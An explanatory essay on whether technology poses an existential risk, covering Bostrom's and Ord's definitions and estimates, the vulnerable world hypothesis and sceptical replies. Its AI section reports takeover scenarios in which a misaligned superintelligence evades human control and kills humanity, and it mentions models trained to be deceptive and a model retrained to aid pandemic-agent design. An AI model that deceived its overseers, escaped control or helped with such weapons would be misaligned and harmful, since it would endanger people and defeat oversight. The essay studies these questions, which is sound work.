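# The dispute over whether technology poses an existential risk

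## What the claim says and why it is unusual

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since the mid-twentieth century, some scientists and philosophers have argued that technology is now the main source of such risk. They point to nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, artificial intelligence (AI) and, less often, physics experiments. Some critics reply that the idea is too speculative to carry weight in public decisions. Others agree that it is speculative but still take it seriously. All of them have much the same evidence, and much of the dispute is about how to judge such a claim.

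"Existential risk" has a fairly exact meaning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, applied the term in *Existential Risks* (2002) to risks whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) refined this to the potential for "desirable future development", which makes the definition depend on a judgment about which futures are good. Toby Ord's book for general readers, *The Precipice* (2020), defines existential risks more briefly as those that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The event itself is called an existential catastrophe. Philosophers still argue over the details, and Hilary Greaves surveys the rival definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

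Ord sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of world that becomes permanent. Extinction leaves a world without humans. Unrecoverable collapse leaves humans without civilisation and unable to rebuild it. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives, but in a terrible form that nobody can ever change.

Permanence is a demanding condition. Bostrom remarks that one might expect survivors to rebuild even after a global thermonuclear war, so anyone who proposes a permanent collapse has to explain why recovery would fail. A tyranny would also have to be permanent. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years as horrible but something humanity could recover from. His scheme is looser than Ord's in one respect, since it also covers a permanent plateau, in which progress stops far below the technology that humanity could have reached. Such a world could be fairly comfortable,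 and not everyone would call it a catastrophe.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, including harm from which humanity could recover. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage and another of the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 percent of the people then alive, which meets the first threshold but not the second and falls far short of an existential catastrophe.

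The best-known reason for treating the existential cases separately comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction would also prevent all future generations. He thought most people believed the opposite.

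Risks also differ by origin. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars threaten humanity whatever it does, and researchers can count past events in the geological and astronomical record. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimated 1 in 120,000 chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide will strike in the coming century. Technological risks come from human inventions, most of them less than a lifetime old. The distinction is not always clear. ÓhÉigeartaigh groups natural pandemics with the human-caused threats because their spread depends so much on how people live and mix.

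### Where the idea came from

People have told stories about the end of the world for about as long as they have been writing, but nearly always with survivors or an afterlife. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) traces the idea of a final, natural human extinction to the nineteenth century, after the zoologist Georges Cuvier had shown that species die out. Scientists agreed on almost no mechanism that could cause human extinction until the second half of the twentieth century, when nuclear weapons provided one. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In the same year the mathematician John von Neumann, who had contributed to American nuclear weapons, published *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) in *Fortune*, as part of a commissioned series that, according to The Free Press, was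 otherwise about America's "fabulous future" in 1980. Von Neumann argued that the danger came from technology in general, not just the bomb. Industry had earlier eased the tensions it created by spreading over more of the globe, but the effects of technology were now global, so there was nowhere left to spread. Nor could anyone keep the useful techniques and discard the dangerous ones, because they were largely the same. He offered no cure, asking only for "patience, flexibility, intelligence", but took some hope from the fact that humanity had come through similar tests before.

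For the next few decades the worry was mostly about nuclear war. In the 1980s it came to include nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests worldwide. Ord writes that the conversation faded when the Cold War ended. Beard and Torres date the present research field to Bostrom's 2002 paper. Earlier writers had mostly studied one threat at a time and asked about extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Bostrom treated all the threats as one class and asked what could stop humanity from ever fulfilling its potential. Beard and Torres describe three waves of work since then. Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to go beyond their biological limits, led the first. The second grew with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and with longtermism, an ethical view that gives great weight to future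 generations. Much of the third wave consists of researchers with ties to disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, who focus more on how global systems fail than on single causes.

### Three claims in one sentence

"Technology poses an existential risk" can mean that technology could cause an existential catastrophe, that it is likely enough to do so this century to matter, or that preventing such a catastrophe should be a leading priority. People often argue for one of these claims and conclude another.

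The easiest claim to accept is that extinction is possible. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, and he knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be its primary cause, but he holds that nobody can rule extinction out. A reader can agree with all of this and still believe the chance is tiny.

Probability takes more argument, as the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 shows. Shortly afterwards, President Kennedy put the chance that it would have ended in nuclear war between one in three and even. Ord, drawing on later evidence about Soviet weapons in Cuba, puts it at 10 to 50 percent. But he warns against reading such figures as the chance that humanity would have ended. They must first be multiplied by the chance that the war would have destroyed humanity or its civilisation for good, which he calls far from certain. For illustration,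 if the chance of war was 30 percent and the chance that the war would have done such damage was 5 percent, the combined chance was 1.5 percent.

People who accept the probability claim have mostly given much higher estimates of the total risk from all causes. In 2002 Bostrom thought it misguided to put the risk below 25 percent, though he gave no time frame. In 2013 he described 10 to 20 percent for this century as typical among people who had studied the matter, and Ord's later estimate of about one in six is in the same range.

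Whether prevention deserves priority depends partly on values and partly on whether anyone knows what would help. Bostrom's rule of thumb, which he calls maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He had written in 2002 that even a probability of about 1 percent would deserve very serious attention because so much is at stake. Somebody who shares his view of the stakes can therefore reject his probability estimates and still give prevention priority. Others may think the probability considerable but put other work first, either because no proposed measure seems likely to reduce it or because they think relieving present suffering matters more. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites critics who say that talk of extinction draws attention away from catastrophes that marginalised and indigenous peoples are living through now.

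The best-known public statement on AI and extinction is a single sentence that many leading technologists signed in 2023. It calls for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, so people who think the chance is 1 percent and people who think it is 50 percent could both sign it.

### Probability, with a house fire

A few ideas about probability are useful for following this dispute, and they also apply to a homeowner deciding whether to insure against fire. Suppose 1 in 1,000 houses in her country burns down each year. That figure is a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable cases. The set, here all the houses in the country, is the reference class. If she knows nothing special about her own house, she might put the probability that it will burn down this year at 1 in 1,000. A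 degree of belief expressed as a probability is a credence, and her credence before she considers a particular piece of evidence is her prior.

Then an electrician finds old wiring. If 30 percent of the houses that burn have old wiring, against 5 percent of all houses, her credence should rise sixfold, to 6 in 1,000. The expected loss on a $300,000 house rises from $300 to $1,800 a year, so a premium that seemed too high may now be worth paying. She still doesn't expect a fire, and the absence of one wouldn't show that buying the insurance was a mistake.

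She could have started from a different reference class, such as wooden houses, and got a different base rate. The choice hardly matters for houses, because even a narrow class has thousands of members and the insurer has the records. It is much less clear which class to use for humanity. Ord notes that mammal species typically last around a million years, which taken alone would make extinction roughly a 1-in-10,000 event per century. But no other mammal has built a hydrogen bomb or a vaccine, so it is hard to say how far the average for mammals applies to humans. Another possible class is inventions. Thousands have appeared and none has ended humanity, but most never could have. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that researchers have no similar extinctions to draw on and "must fumble in the dark".

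The probabilities in this debate are credences. By the probability of a catastrophe, Bostrom means roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on present evidence. In his example, a cave is unsafe to enter if you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives there, even if it turns out to be empty. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because those who had to decide could not be sure. This is the right sense of "risk" for making decisions. It also makes "there is a risk" easy to assert, since ignorance alone is enough to make it true. The important question is therefore how large a credence the evidence supports.

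### Why the hypothesis is hard to test

Most claims about danger are eventually tested against evidence. When an aircraft crashes, for example, investigators find out why and engineers change the design. Bostrom points out that people cannot manage existential risks by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it, because they could not recover from the first failure. No existential catastrophe has ever occurred, so there is no case to study. Extinction would leave nobody to record it, and people living through a collapse or a dystopia could not know for a very long time, if ever, that it was permanent. Survival can also look easier than it was, because people can only look back over history from a world that survived.

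Scientists can still test parts of the hypothesis. Nuclear winter depends on how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, which they can model, though their results differ. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one team that expects more than 5 billion deaths from a war between Russia and the United States, and another that predicts much less soot and milder effects. Resolving this disagreement would help a good deal, but it would not show whether the survivors could rebuild.

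The cause of a future catastrophe may also not exist yet. Michael Nielsen (2024) points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that the atomic bomb would have sounded absurd a few decades before Hiroshima, since it destroys a city by bringing together two inert lumps of material, each light enough for one person to carry, in the right way. Admiral William Leahy, a wartime chief of staff who knew explosives well, said that the bomb would never go off. Even after the principle was known, the designers of the thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954 expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15 (Nielsen 2026, *Which Future?*). These cases show that experts can miss a danger entirely or underestimate one they built themselves, but they don't establish that a worse invention is coming, and a sceptic may fairly ask for more than an analogy.

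Finally, what people believe about the danger can change it. The astronomer Carl Sagan campaigned publicly on nuclear winter from 1983, and according to Beard and Torres, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev later credited Sagan as a major influence on ending proliferation. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from more than 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,500. If warnings contributed to that fall, the absence of a nuclear war since is weak evidence that they were exaggerated. Nielsen notes more generally that a strong enough argument for a risk will probably lead people to avert it. Belief in a danger can also increase it, since a government that fears annihilation may take dangerous steps to prevent it.

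### What "speculative" can mean

Both sides use the word "speculative" for three different complaints. It can mean that a claim lacks direct evidence, because nobody has observed an instance of the thing; that it rests on a chain of assumptions, each open to doubt; or that it is improbable. A claim can be open to one of these complaints without being open to the others. In October 1962 nobody had ever seen two nuclear powers fight a nuclear war, but Kennedy still thought one might be as likely as not. A large asteroid strike this century is very improbable, but the evidence about asteroids is good, and hardly anyone calls the danger speculative.

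The complaint about chains can be illustrated with the AI scenario that ÓhÉigeartaigh links most directly to extinction. In that scenario, developers build a system with superhuman planning ability, its goals differ from human ones, it evades human control, and its actions kill everyone rather than doing some lesser harm. If each of these four steps has a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole scenario is about 6 percent. At 80 percent per step, it is 41 percent. Small disagreements about each step therefore produce a large disagreement about the total, and readers of a vivid story can overlook how many steps it requires. But several different chains may lead to extinction, so a low probability for one does not mean that the total is low.

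Sceptics often make separate complaints at once. Nielsen reports the common objection that AI scenarios sound like poor science fiction, both poorly argued and unlikely to happen. Bostrom concedes that direct evidence is lacking. He writes that most of the existential risk of the next century may lie in "rather speculative scenarios" to which nobody can assign a precise probability by rigorous methods, but that a risk isn't negligible just because it is hard to quantify. He is right, but being hard to quantify doesn't make a risk large either. An estimate of 20 percent needs as much justification as an estimate of one in a million.

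## The case for accepting the hypothesis

The general case for the hypothesis rests on technological progress as a whole rather than on any particular weapon or machine. As people learn more about nature, they gain more power to build and, by the same means, more power to destroy. As methods get cheaper, the power to destroy spreads from a few governments to many people, and to machines that act without a human decision. Laws, treaties and police forces adapt more slowly than the technology, and a single failure is enough if humanity cannot recover from it. Von Neumann made much of this argument in a 1955 essay. Nielsen gives a recent version in *ASI existential risk* (2025), somewhat against his own inclinations, since he spent much of his career working on how to speed up science.

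His main example of knowledge that is both useful and dangerous is quantum mechanics, which made possible semiconductors and much of molecular biology but also helped lead to nuclear weapons. He thinks nobody could have had the benefits without the dangers. That isn't true of all research. *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk Ord gave in February 2024, describes work that helps almost only with defence, such as better filtering of indoor air and metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and could reveal a new virus before anyone has symptoms. But the argument only requires that some knowledge is dangerous and that people want it for other reasons.

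The evidence that destructive power is spreading is clearest in biology. Nielsen reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain a freely available AI model so that it gave far more help with making pandemic agents. People with good instructions can still fail in the laboratory. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo mostly failed, although it had gained more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training, and its leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse. By one historian's account, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, yet the cult's attacks killed only dozens. Some organised, educated people do want to end the world, and a very capable AI system could supply the competence that Aum lacked.

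Institutions usually catch up with new technologies. People allow an innovation, wait for problems and then fix them, as governments did for the ozone layer with the Montreal Protocol, and Nielsen grants that this has worked for thousands of technologies. He also gives sceptics a good argument. Someone in 5000 BCE who learned that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power would have predicted general ruin, because they could not have foreseen the rule of law. But the method works only if small failures come well before large ones and people learn from them. Covid tested the second condition. Ord notes that scientists had several vaccines ready within a year, sooner than experts had expected and well short of the previous record of ten years, but that Britain and the United States then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic.

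The claim that one failure is enough relies on the way small risks accumulate. If the chance of an unrecoverable failure is 1 in 1,000 each year, it comes to about 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. A civilisation that hopes to last must therefore push the yearly risk towards zero. But this calculation doesn't show what the yearly risk is, and it might already be one in a million. Technology could also become more destructive without ever becoming able to cause extinction, depending on what there is to discover.

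### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

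Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the chain reaction. Real bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but nobody could have known that in 1933. Bostrom supposes instead that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could beg other physicists not to publish, but to persuade them he would have to tell them why. A government could close the physics departments, but the expelled students would speculate about the reason. After a few cities had been destroyed, it could confiscate glass and batteries, though not all of them. Bostrom's optimistic ending has abandoned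 cities, paid informers and on-the-spot executions for possessing forbidden materials.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition is roughly the present state of the world. Governments cannot reliably stop small groups before they act, and states have no dependable way to solve shared problems when their vital security interests conflict. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. If they were one person in a million, there would be about 8,000 of them.

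Easily made weapons are one of several kinds of vulnerability. A technology might also give an advantage to whoever strikes first. If missile submarines had been easy to track, neither superpower in the Cold War could have counted on being able to retaliate, and each would have had reason to fear waiting. A third kind of technology might give billions of people an incentive to do small harms that add up, as fossil fuels would have done if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide. In the last kind, people acting in good faith cause a disaster because they don't see the danger. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter, which he thinks has a negligible chance of happening unless the safety analysis contains a mistake.

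Bostrom sets the threshold for "devastation" at the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, which is lower than readers may expect. Either would be a global catastrophe, but humanity could recover from it. He mentions a stronger version of the hypothesis, which requires an existential catastrophe, but he does not rely on it, so citing the paper as an argument for extinction overstates his claim. He calls even the weaker version an open question, but adds that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

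A vulnerable world could still avoid catastrophe, and Bostrom considers several ways it might. Halting all technological progress is hardly realistic, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous lines of research and speeding up protective ones. That assumes researchers can partly predict which discoveries will be dangerous, so he amends his urn metaphor by giving the balls textures that hint at their colour.

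Changing people's motives would do little against a weapon that anyone can make. Bostrom suggests that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves, might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether a catastrophe would take one such person or a million, so he treats each order of magnitude as equally likely. Halving the residual shrinks it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10 percent of a range of three orders and 5 percent of a range of six.

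The remaining option is policing good enough to stop almost anyone who starts preparing an attack, together with global governance strong enough to bind states. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, and calculates that at $140 per person a year this would cost less than 1 percent of world output. He deliberately leaves the drawbacks for others to weigh, but they are serious. A person can accept the hypothesis and still reject this remedy, because a world authority with such powers could itself create the unrecoverable dystopia on Ord's list.

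In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) describes an opposing Friendly World Hypothesis, roughly the view that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even if it stays semi-anarchic. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range. Much technology policy is already based on the friendly view, which Nielsen took for granted for most of his life. For example, governments ban asbestos or leaded petrol once the harm is known, but leave the underlying basic research alone. The record of past inventions supports the friendly view, though for most of that record large-scale destruction was very difficult for anybody. The two hypotheses can hardly be tested directly, because they concern everything that anyone could ever invent, and because the danger of each invention depends on the defences that exist at the time, as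 the danger of fire in a city depends on whether there is a fire brigade.

### Recipes for ruin

"Recipe for ruin" is Nielsen's term for a cheap, easy method by which a person or small group could do catastrophic damage to humanity. *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) approaches the idea by imagining an all-knowing oracle. Someone might ask it whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could, without arousing suspicion, follow a simple recipe for a device that destroys the world. Or they might ask whether any easily made, low-energy arrangement of 1,000 protons, neutrons and electrons would destroy it. The answers depend on the laws of physics and on what people can already make, not on AI. In his later notes, Nielsen adds that they also depend on accidents of history, since whether a molecule can set off a pandemic depends partly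 on what existing immune systems can fight.

The oracle separates whether such a recipe is possible from whether anyone would find it, two questions that people tend to conflate. Many arguments about AI begin with a machine that can do practically anything, and listeners reasonably object that no machine could. The oracle lets them first consider whether a recipe exists, a question on which physicists and economists tend to have different hunches. A recipe might exist and never be found. Nielsen thinks most possible technologies will never be discovered, because there are too many arrangements of matter to search. He still expects, as a matter of intuition, that a superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, could find recipes for ruin in the near future. Someone would then have to get the recipe past the system's safeguards and want to use it.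 If any one of these steps is very unlikely, the overall danger is small.

The usual argument that no such recipe exists is that it would already have occurred in nature. People often illustrate this with ice-nine, an imaginary form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. Ice-nine is solid at room temperature and turns any liquid water it touches into more ice-nine, so one crystal dropped in the sea would freeze the oceans. This would need no great source of energy, so something could end the world without being very powerful. But water molecules have been colliding in the oceans for billions of years. According to the argument, if a seed crystal were possible, one would have formed by now and nobody would be alive.

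Nielsen agrees that ice-nine is unlikely to form by chance in the next thousand years, but he doesn't extend this reasoning to deliberate design. The number of ways to arrange a group of molecules grows exponentially with the size of the group. Billions of years of random motion have therefore produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, and a chemist who understands water doesn't have to search the rest at random.

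About 2.4 billion years ago, some cyanobacteria evolved a form of photosynthesis that released oxygen, which had been only a trace gas in the atmosphere. The oxygen very likely poisoned many other organisms and caused a mass extinction. This shows that a small chemical innovation can change a whole planet if it copies itself. However, the change was slow, life survived it, and humans now breathe the oxygen.

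Mirror bacteria are a more worrying candidate. These are hypothetical organisms made from the mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Some scientists believe that immune systems would not recognise them and that they would spread unchecked. Nielsen reports that many of the researchers who had been working towards mirror life have publicly given it up. Evolution would probably never have produced a mirror organism, because evolution works by small changes and all the organism's molecules would have to be reversed together. The argument from nature is therefore strong only for things that have arisen many times in nature. The number of recipes remains unknown and may be zero. Nielsen also imagines a planet with magnesium sands and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, where fire is unknown until a chemist learns to light one and burns the surface of the world. He has checked the chemistry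 only roughly, and even if it is right, the story doesn't show that Earth is such a planet, only that the inhabitants of one might not know it.

### Ord's estimates

Ord is unusual in having given numerical estimates for nearly every source of existential risk. His 2020 figures are his own judgments of the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. In 2024 he said whether some of them had risen or fallen, but gave no new numbers.

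| Source of risk | Ord's estimate, 2020 | Direction, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 1 in 6 | not given |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | mixed |
| Unforeseen human causes | 1 in 30 | not given |
| Other human causes, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | not given |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | down |
| All natural causes | at most about 1 in 2,000 | not given |

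The natural figure is an upper limit that Ord takes from the fossil record. Nearly all of the total comes from technologies that are new or do not yet exist. Nuclear war adds only a tenth of a percent, since Ord knew of no scientific account of how a war with current arsenals could lead to extinction. Without AI, the total risk is about 9 percent if the other causes are independent. But most of that comes from engineered pandemics and the two catch-all rows, for which there is no record of past cases. The large estimates therefore rest mostly on the kind of argument set out above.

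Ord says that his figures show only the right order of magnitude and that each could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means anything from about 3 to 30 percent. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a researcher who writes as MichaelA finds even this surprisingly precise. He points out that the error could be lopsided, since the true risk from AI could be a hundred times lower than 1 in 10 but not a hundred times higher.

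Ord gave specific reasons for his revisions. He lowered the climate risk partly because people have moved emissions off the worst path that scientists had modelled, and partly because scientists now think the climate is less likely to be extremely sensitive to carbon dioxide. He raised the nuclear risk after Russia invaded Ukraine, with the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals due to expire and funding for arms-control work collapsing. In 2024 he thought that competition between companies had raised the risk from AI and that government attention had lowered it. He considered language models a mixed change, reassuring in that they weren't agents pursuing their own goals, as the systems in the classic scenario were. That reassurance has weakened, since Ord now describes models that reinforcement learning has made goal-seeking and sometimes deceptive, according to Metacast's summary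 of the podcast *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025).

### The argument about AI

In 2025 and 2026, people who consider AI an existential risk argued that companies were trying to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to align it, that is, to give it the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, hold that conflict with humans would then be nearly inevitable, and that humans would lose as badly as the best chess players lose to computers. The AI would not need to hate humans to kill them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations", in a statement quoted in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025). A review in Lawfare objects that the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system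 would actually win, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman one. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, consider a wider range of extinction scenarios, which they sort by who intends the killing: a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, the AI itself, or nobody.

This classification helps separate loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, from misuse, in which people do harm with AI that works as they want. Some scenarios are neither, such as the one where nobody intends to kill. In that scenario, robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy. Solar panels and other machinery then replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most people starve.

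Nielsen thinks the usual emphasis on rogue machines is a mistake, because people who find them implausible then dismiss the whole risk. He sees the basic danger as the power that superintelligence would provide, whoever uses it. A perfectly obedient system would solve the control problem but would still help a doomsday cultist. He also argues that alignment work brings dangerous capabilities closer by making AI more attractive to customers. Someone who expects the first misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone would reply that control has to come first, which is right if their assumption holds. The distinction between loss of control and misuse also affects how to read Ord's 1 in 10 estimate. MichaelA notes that Ord mainly had an AI takeover in mind and didn't make clear whether the estimate includes misuse.

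### The missing path

An obvious objection is that nobody has shown in detail how any of this would lead to extinction. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats risk as the product of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. He grants that the exposure here is enormous, but objects that the hazard is identified only as "AI", which is too vague a term for so serious a claim.

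Critch and Tsimerman wrote fairly detailed scenarios for people who ask "But how?", though the endings are less complete. They count an event as omnicide if it kills all or almost all humans. In their story of war between states almost everyone dies, and in their story of a robotics company that releases pathogens "most humans die". Critch and Tsimerman don't explain what happens to the survivors or why they could not rebuild. In the stories where nobody intends the killing, the machines keep the planet, so a human recovery is hard to imagine. In the story where the AI means to kill, machines finally harvest all living things for materials, including the last people. In another story, terrorists who want to kill everyone rehearse their attack in simulated worlds, but Critch and Tsimerman don't describe the attack or explain how it could reach everyone. They therefore don't show how a global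 catastrophe caused by misuse would become an existential one.

Nielsen gives two reasons not to expect a complete path to catastrophe. Convincing instructions for ending the world would themselves be dangerous, so responsible people will not publish them or even try to work them out. And any path that humans can fully describe does not require superhuman intelligence, so it leaves out whatever a superintelligence would add. Chess makes the second reason easier to accept, since a player can be sure of losing to a good program without being able to predict its moves. But that confidence comes from a long record of games, and there is no such record for superintelligence.

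Nielsen admits that both obstacles would exist even if the worry were "total baloney". If people would fail to produce a path whether or not the danger is real, their failure is only weak evidence against the danger, and the reasons for the failure are no evidence in its favour. The mathematician Timothy Gowers ran into some of this himself in January 2025, when he argued with Yudkowsky for three hours in a recorded conversation that was never released. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now thinks that the other side had long had answers to his objections, though he is not sure that the answers are good enough. He has since joined the scientific advisory panel of an AI safety institute that Tsimerman founded, partly because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be.

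## The case for rejecting the hypothesis

Most people who reject the hypothesis accept that extinction is possible but think it is far too unlikely for the hypothesis to deserve belief. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the evidence is too weak to support such an unlikely claim. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect societies to adapt to dangerous technologies as they spread. Others, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, argue that a great deal would have to go wrong before everyone died.

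### Too little evidence for so unlikely a claim

Thorstad spent three years at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where half his job was to work on longtermism. He starts from the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" he means implausible, or having a low prior. In *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, a podcast interview with Pierson and Gibert, he admitted that arguments about which claims are implausible mostly come down to people's priors, but he gave some reasons for his own. Many species last for millions of years. Only one mammal species is known to have died out from disease, a rat on a single island, and humans are far more numerous and widespread than that rat and can make vaccines. When pressed for a number on another podcast, he put existential risk a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's 1 in 6. That is roughly 1 in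 600, which is still higher than Ord's figure for nuclear war.

Ord puts the chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) searches Ord's book *The Precipice* for the argument behind that number. He finds worrying facts, but none on the scale of an existential catastrophe. Ord describes experiments that make viruses more transmissible, and leaks from secure laboratories. But the largest casualty figure in a thousand-page report on such experiments, commissioned by the American government, was 80 million. Ord also describes the Soviet biological weapons programme, with its 9,000 scientists and its reported tons of smallpox and plague. Thorstad cites a leading expert's judgment that, as far as outsiders know, twenty years of work never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome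 of even one battle.

Ord notes that biotechnology is reaching more and more people, and asks what will happen when they include a group like Aum Shinrikyo. Thorstad replies that Ord's question is not an argument. He also denies that Aum set out to destroy humanity. If he is right, supporters of the hypothesis lose their best-known example of a group with that aim. When he asks effective altruists for an argument, they say publishing it would be dangerous. He once asked a senior figure in the movement why they didn't tell the CIA, and got no answer.

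Thorstad's evidence has gaps too. He remarks that nobody thinks 10,000 repetitions of Covid would include an existential catastrophe. Readers of his post answered that the right comparison is with 10,000 natural pandemics of all kinds, some far deadlier than Covid. They also pointed out that Ord's estimate runs to 2100, so the limits of amateur biology in 2023 may be a poor guide to what amateurs could do in 2085. Ord's figure also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so the record of extinct mammals is relevant to only part of it. These replies show that Thorstad has not established a very low risk, but they don't supply the argument for 1 in 30 that he asked for.

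He applies the same test to AI. Many accounts of how AI could overpower humanity rely on an intelligence explosion, in which a machine improves its own design, becomes better at improving it, and soon far surpasses humans. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, focuses on the growth this would require. In one of Bostrom's models, the machine is twice as intelligent after 7.5 months and a thousand times as intelligent after 17.9, and its intelligence then rises without limit as the 18-month mark gets closer. Fast growth seldom lasts. A famous 1960 model extrapolated world population growth to an infinite number of people by 2026, but the United Nations now expects the population to level off. Research also tends to get harder once people have made the easy discoveries. Between 1971 and 2014, the capacity of computer hardware doubled about every two years, but the productivity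 of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold.

Hardware kept improving because companies kept adding researchers and money, so one reply is that AI systems able to do the research themselves could expand the supply of researchers as the systems multiply. Whether that would outweigh the growing difficulty of making improvements is an open question. An AI also wouldn't need to be a thousand times more intelligent than a person to be dangerous, since millions of copies of a system as capable as a good engineer would be powerful enough to worry about. Thorstad complains in Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* that people retreat to weaker versions of the singularity when challenged. He may be right that they do, but his objections to explosive growth don't refute the weaker versions.

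### Regression to the inscrutable

Thorstad sees a larger pattern in these cases, which he calls "regression to the inscrutable", in which effective altruists have placed more and more confidence in the risks that are hardest to examine. Researchers looked closely at asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, and found that none of them was likely to end humanity. He thinks these findings should have lowered everyone's estimate of the total risk. Instead, people turned to engineered pathogens and future AI, about which there is much less evidence, and he compares them to the boy who cried wolf.

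Pierson and Gibert objected that concern should shift to the less-studied risks, because if the well-studied ones are small, most of whatever danger exists must lie among the others. Thorstad agreed only about how the danger is distributed. Suppose an author knows that one of the fifty sentences in her book is false. If she checks forty-nine and finds them true, she can be nearly sure that the last one is false. But if she has no independent reason to think there is an error, finding forty-nine true sentences should make her more confident in the whole book. Thorstad thinks people who shift their concern to the remaining risks are assuming, without evidence, that one of the risks will be fatal.

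How far the remaining estimates should fall depends on what the risks have in common. If five unrelated dangers each had a 2 percent chance of ending humanity this century, the total risk would be nearly 10 percent. If research ruled out four of them, the total would drop to 2 percent, but the risk from the fifth would stay the same, because a survey of asteroids provides no evidence about viruses. Thorstad thinks the fifth estimate should fall too. That follows if the same people produced all five estimates by the same methods, since their mistakes about the first four would be a reason to distrust the fifth.

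Even if everyone had reasoned well, concern would still focus on the risks that are hard to study. Scientists can study natural risks because those have a long record, which also shows that they are small. New technologies have no such record.

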